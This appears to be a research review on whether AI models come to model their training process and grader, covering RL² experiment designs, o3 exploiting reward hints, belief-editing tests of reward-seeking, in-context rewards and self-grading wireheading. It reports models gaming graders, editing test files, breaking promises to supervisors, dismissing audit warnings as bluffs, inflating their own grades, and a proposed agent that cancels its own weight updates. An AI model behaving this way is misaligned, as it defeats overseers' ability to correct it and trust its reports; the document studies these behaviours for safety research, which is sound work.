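*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* lists as an open question whether a system can come to model its own training process, or just its objective. An ordinary RL² agent is a poor candidate because the program clears the agent's memory before it could observe the effect of an update. A test would need an agent whose memory lasts through several updates. It would also help to vary the learning rate between stretches of training, sometimes setting it to zero, and to give the agent the current rate as an input.

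Researchers could then train a small network to predict, from the agent's hidden state, which arm the agent will favour after the next update. If this worked better than assuming that the agent will keep its current preferences, the hidden state would contain information about the coming change.

Testing whether a reading network can recover the update from an agent's hidden states requires an untrained agent as a control. Mikulik and colleagues found that the hidden states of even untrained networks resembled the ideal player's quite closely, and suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own state. A reading network could therefore extract a record of recent rewards from an untrained agent and compute the update itself. Only information beyond what an untrained agent provides would count as learned.

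Kuo and colleagues warn that reading information out of a hidden state shows only a correlation. In their comparisons, a translated state must also lead to the same choices as the original. To test for training awareness, researchers could copy the hidden state from a period with a high learning rate into one where the rate is zero, and see whether the agent's choices change to match.

The most direct test would let the agent act on the information. An extra arm could deduct half a point and cancel the next weight update. After training, researchers would freeze the weights and vary only the displayed learning rate. An agent that uses information about its training to protect its current behaviour should choose this arm when the displayed rate is high but not when it is zero.

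A high rate of cancelling would not be enough to show awareness, because the habit could persist without it. When the agent cancels an update, the half point it loses by doing so never affects its weights, so training can't teach it to stop. The habit would probably appear at both settings of the display, which is why comparing them matters.

The environment should also be as simple as possible. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it is not capable enough or has not trained for long enough, so they made their tests easy so that any incentive a learner could detect would show up in its behaviour.

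## Can a model know about its training without being shown its reward?

An RL² agent receives its reward at every step but has no information about the algorithm that trains it. Language models in ordinary reinforcement learning never receive their reward as an input, yet some write about graders, scores and training runs while they work on a task.

### Where the score goes

A language model's observation is its prompt, and its actions are the words it writes. After the model finishes an answer, a program called a grader scores it. For coding tasks, the grader may run unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code works. The optimiser then uses the score to change the weights, as in PPO. The score is computed after the model has stopped writing, and the next prompt does not include it.

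A language model has the concept of reward even if it is never shown its own, because its pretraining text includes descriptions of graders, reward functions and the training of language models. If the model reasons about what the hidden tests check, writes its code to suit them, and scores higher than it would have otherwise, the training update strengthens that reasoning along with the code, although the model never sees the score.

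Something like this seems to happen. In a 2026 post, OpenAI says that during some of their capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, o3 and its newer models came to reason more about how a task is rewarded, graded or overseen. OpenAI calls this reasoning metagaming, and it increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

Models don't always write down their reasoning about being graded. Anthropic reports significant rates of such reasoning in Claude Mythos 5, some of it unwritten. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects further evidence from Anthropic's models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness, though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers steered Claude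 Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model had been using information about the grader to earn some of its reward, even though it did not receive the grader's scores.

### A hint about the grading

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a forum post by researchers who studied o3, describes a deliberately trivial test. The model is instructed to output one kind of number, but a field elsewhere in the prompt contains a hint that an odd number will earn reward. The researchers compared how often the hint was followed by an early and a late checkpoint (saved copies of the model) from o3's capabilities training and by the o3 that OpenAI released.

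The late checkpoint followed the hint when the field was called "reward", and over the course of training the model also followed it more often when the field was called "score" or "grade". It did not follow the hint when the field was called "cost", "loss" or "evaluation". This counts against the simplest explanation, that the model follows any conspicuous hint. The result for "evaluation" is puzzling because, unlike a cost or a loss, an evaluation is not something people try to keep low. The model's associations with particular words may therefore matter as well as their meaning.

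When the researchers encoded the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language notorious for being unreadable, the late checkpoint decoded it in its written reasoning and then exploited it. It sometimes exploited the hint even when the prompt said that this was misaligned and unwanted. Announcing that most answers would be audited did not stop it either. When the prompt warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any answer that exploited the hint, the model sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

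The released o3 followed the hint less than the late checkpoint. In the discussion below the post, participants attributed this to safety training between the two. One of the experimenters thought this training had at least partly masked the tendency, because the released model often wrote at length about being in an alignment test when it declined the hint.

The test's obvious weakness, which the post acknowledges, is that nobody cares whether the number is odd, so the model has to guess what the exercise is for. It considered nearly every plausible reading, and in some cases reasoned that the developers wanted to see whether it was cunning enough. The test therefore shows a bias towards one reading of an ambiguous task, and that bias grew during training.

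### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted a measure that does not depend on what a model writes about itself. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. If that is right, changing the belief should change the behaviour. They change it by training the model on invented documents:

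1. They describe a fictional world in which some authority has a preference. For example, OpenAI's code grader gives higher marks to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, than to ordinary loops.
2. A language model expands the description into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. These describe what the authority prefers and never show a model acting on it, so there is no behaviour to imitate.
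3. They do the same for a second authority with the opposite preference, for example users who prefer loops, and train one copy of the model on both sets.
4. They train a second copy on the reverse, with a grader that prefers loops and users who prefer comprehensions.
5. Both copies solve the same coding tasks, and the researchers compare how often each one uses comprehensions.

The experiment included a second authority because it failed without one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that serves its users could likewise infer that they want whatever the grader rewards. Setting the two authorities against each other prevents this inference.

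The measure is a difference in log-odds:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

In the example, *p*₁ is the rate of comprehensions in the copy that believes the grader prefers them, and *p*₂ is the rate in the copy that believes the grader prefers loops. A positive gap means that the model shifts towards what it believes the grader prefers. The measure uses odds because rates near 0 or 100 per cent have little room to move. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.5, and so does a rise from 90 to about 93 per cent.

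The researchers first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks the method identified the right authority every time. It did worse with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to how that version was trained, partly because gpt-oss-120b had favoured the grader to begin with.

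They then took four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training, and made 36 fine-tuned copies of each, one for every combination of three points of coding style, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The balance between the other authorities (users, leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law) changed much less. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some others, including a set of realistic agentic coding exercises.

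Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the procedure with honesty. The documents now described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't complete its coding task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

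| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In one case the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, worked out that the unit tests would fail if it gave up honestly, made the promise and broke it. The 87 per cent is close to the rate before the model saw any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion did not make the model worse. The large change was in the other copy, which became honest once it believed that honesty would earn a high score. A second test, in which the model is pressured to falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

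The method also picked out models known to cheat. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks, rewarding them for passing the tests without checking how they did it, and both had learned to edit the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, the gap was 2 points for the original and 15 for the cheating version. The documents mentioned no way of cheating, so the models that learned to cheat had apparently also developed a broader tendency to follow graders' preferences.

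All the o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning on millions of words may also change more than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get the documents to work, so it would be hard to tell whether a null result in a new model was due to the model or the documents.

Having beliefs about a grader does not amount to training awareness either. Højmark and colleagues include graders in tests and monitors in deployment as well as graders in training, and their documents changed what the model believed the grader preferred, not whether it believed a score would alter its weights. Some transcripts come closer to training awareness. One late checkpoint guessed that it was "maybe" in a reinforcement learning environment and chose its quotation marks accordingly. It was guessing that the current episode counted toward training, though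 this copy had just read thousands of documents about such environments.

### Is reward the motive?

Turner cautions that a model's talk of higher reward does not show that reward is its primary goal. The same caution applies when a model reasons about graders, because it may just be repeating a pattern from its training text, in which AI systems often reason about reward.

An experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) gives this caution some support. It used the ordinary gpt-oss-20b, although most of the paper concerns models trained to follow a written constitution. The researchers began some requests with a paragraph in which the user claims to be John, a grader on the model's training run who gives low scores for hedging, and asks the model to keep this from OpenAI. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests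 that began with this paragraph and to penalise it for answering harmful requests that did not.

Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to the test requests, with or without the opening paragraph. After 150 steps, it gave harmful answers to 96 per cent of requests with the paragraph and under 1 per cent of requests without it. In its reasoning for the harmful answers, the model treated the grader's wishes as a reason to comply in 94 per cent of cases and noted that the conversation might be a test in 22 per cent. The behaviour carried over to a paraphrase that avoided the original wording, but less to versions in which the user denied being a grader, so the model was responding to the paragraph's meaning.

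The model may not have complied in order to please the grader. The main experiment used the same recipe with a different cue, harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and no one claimed to be a grader. The share of harmful answers from gpt-oss-20b still rose from 8 to 82 per cent within 60 steps. After 120 steps, only 34 per cent of its harmful answers came with reasoning that the rules did not apply, and it often gave no justification at all. Models trained on a constitution argued this way in 92 per cent of their harmful answers, for example that a shiv is "just a small weapon". The same behaviour was rewarded in every case, but the stated reasons varied with the material available to the model. The test with the supposed grader suggests that a model can learn to cite a grader because the prompt mentions one, though Khursheed and colleagues ran it only once.

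Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing what two copies do, not what they write. Their result still leaves the motive open, because their definition deliberately covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it as protection against being changed. The result also falls short of Turner's conditions for a reward optimizer, which include choosing reward over the task and trying to influence the signal. In the promise test, breaking the promise finishes the task, so the model doesn't have to choose between reward and the task. The number test comes closer, because the model gives up what the instruction asked for, but it includes no signal to tamper with.

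The participants in the forum discussion disagreed about the motive too. One argued that only a model interested in reward for the current episode would fall for such a crude hint, because a model with a long-term plan would not want to expose itself. One of the experimenters replied that the model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it, or that the hint was intended. The experimenter added that its capabilities training had not penalised misbehaviour and that developers were unlikely to retrain a model over a toy problem, and concluded that nobody can yet tell which of the two motives a real model has.

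*models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a LessWrong post, questions whether "pursuit" is the right word. It argues that much of the misbehaviour of current models is like a reflex, because the same habits persist even when the conversation gives the model good reason to drop them, whereas a model pursuing reward would adapt. The late o3 checkpoint did adapt in the promise test, where its behaviour reversed with its belief, but its persistence with the number hint under threat of review fits the reflex explanation better.

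### Putting the score in the prompt

Researchers can also give a language model its past rewards as input, as they do with an RL² agent. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), Song, Moeini and colleagues gave a model a numerical reward after each answer, then prompted it again with all its earlier answers and their rewards. The answers improved as this record grew, although the weights stayed fixed, and they improved even when the model scored them itself. Song and colleagues concluded that the model was optimising the reward during use. Earlier systems such as Reflexion (2023) instead turned past attempts into written advice.

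The improvement could come from the earlier answers in the record rather than from the rewards. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) separated these two possible causes in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They used two sets of programming problems, where the reward is the share of unit tests passed, and ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments. Depending on the condition, the model saw its true rewards, random rewards, no rewards, or flipped rewards, so that a program that passed 80 per cent of its tests appeared with a reward of 0.2.

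Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, did clearly better with a record that included true rewards than with no record. It did about as well when the rewards were random or missing, and only slightly worse on the programming problems when they were flipped. By contrast, flipped rewards should hurt an RL² agent on a bandit, because they would lead it to the worse arm.

Kwon and colleagues then tested six models on 360 combinations of model and problem, with the same earlier answers in every condition. In 213 the record did not help. In 133 it helped, but true rewards did no better than random or flipped ones, and in only 14 did true rewards beat both. The last figure is weaker evidence against the reward than it looks, because ties count against the reward and were probably common. If the rewards had no effect and ties never occurred, true rewards would come out on top in at least a third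 of the 147 cases where the record helped, or about 49.

Their measurements of copying are more informative. They gave Qwen ten earlier answers to a problem and counted how often in 500 attempts it copied the worst or the best of them.

| What the prompt contains | Repeats the worst answer | Repeats the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten answers, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
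| Ten answers with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this answer's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True rewards, this answer placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

The rewards do affect the model's answers, since every change is in the direction expected if the model were learning from them. But the model gave the worst answer more than three times as often after seeing it with its low reward as it did without seeing it. Moving the best answer to the end of the prompt had a far larger effect than its reward did. When Kwon and colleagues marked all ten answers as complete failures, the share of new attempts that copied one of them fell only from 30.5 to about 27 per cent.

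Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model mostly imitates its record, which fits how language models learn from examples in general. This conclusion undercuts Song and colleagues' explanation, though not their finding that answers improve. It does not cover every model, because Kwon and colleagues tested none with more than 100 billion parameters and none trained to learn from rewards in its prompt. The models that Jiang and Lin and their colleagues trained over several attempts did learn to use feedback between attempts. A reward in the prompt, like the reward input of an RL² agent, seems to become useful when outer learning has taught the network how to use it.

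### When the model writes the score

In Africa and Ting (2026), *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answered a question and then graded their own answer between 0 and 1. In one condition, this grade was the reward used to update the weights. In another, the model still graded its answer, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

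When a model's own grade was its reward, it could gain by inflating the grade. A model whose summaries deserved about 0.2 would get 0.2 for grading them honestly and 1 for giving itself full marks, regardless of their quality. Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy fell to about 0.05. Averaged over the models, grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92, compared with 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward. Part of the 0.55 gap may come from the accuracy measure, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can give a decent summary a low score. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so models that inflated their grades did not always stop doing the task.

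The models did not need to know that their grades were rewards. Each high grade brought a high reward, and the update made high grades more likely, which is also how the REALab agents learned to carry blocks. Because the models wrote the grades but were not shown them as rewards, this experiment supports the idea that a training signal can produce wireheading on its own.

### What the number adds

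In a bandit, the reward is the only evidence about which arm is good. A language model asked to write a program already has the problem statement, some ability to judge its own code, and perhaps ideas about what graders look for. A reward such as 0.2 adds only the information that a particular attempt did badly. Kwon and colleagues' results suggest that small and mid-sized models make little use of that information.

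The words around a reward number can matter more than the number itself. An RL² agent's reward input has no name, and any meaning it has for the network comes from outer learning. The late o3 checkpoint changed its answer depending on whether a field was called "reward" or "cost", before it had received any reward. It was responding to information about what would score, which it could combine with its existing concept of a grader. The comparison with Qwen-3.5-9B is loose, because o3 had been through far more reinforcement learning and none of these studies gave the o3 checkpoints a record of true and flipped rewards.

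A model with the concept can also doubt what it reads. This is one reason Højmark and colleagues put the false beliefs into the models' weights instead of the prompt. When they stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models suspected a trap. GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and submitted code in the style the user wanted. Another model chose the user's preference because it thought graders would reward that choice, so it was still following a grader, but not the one described in the prompt.
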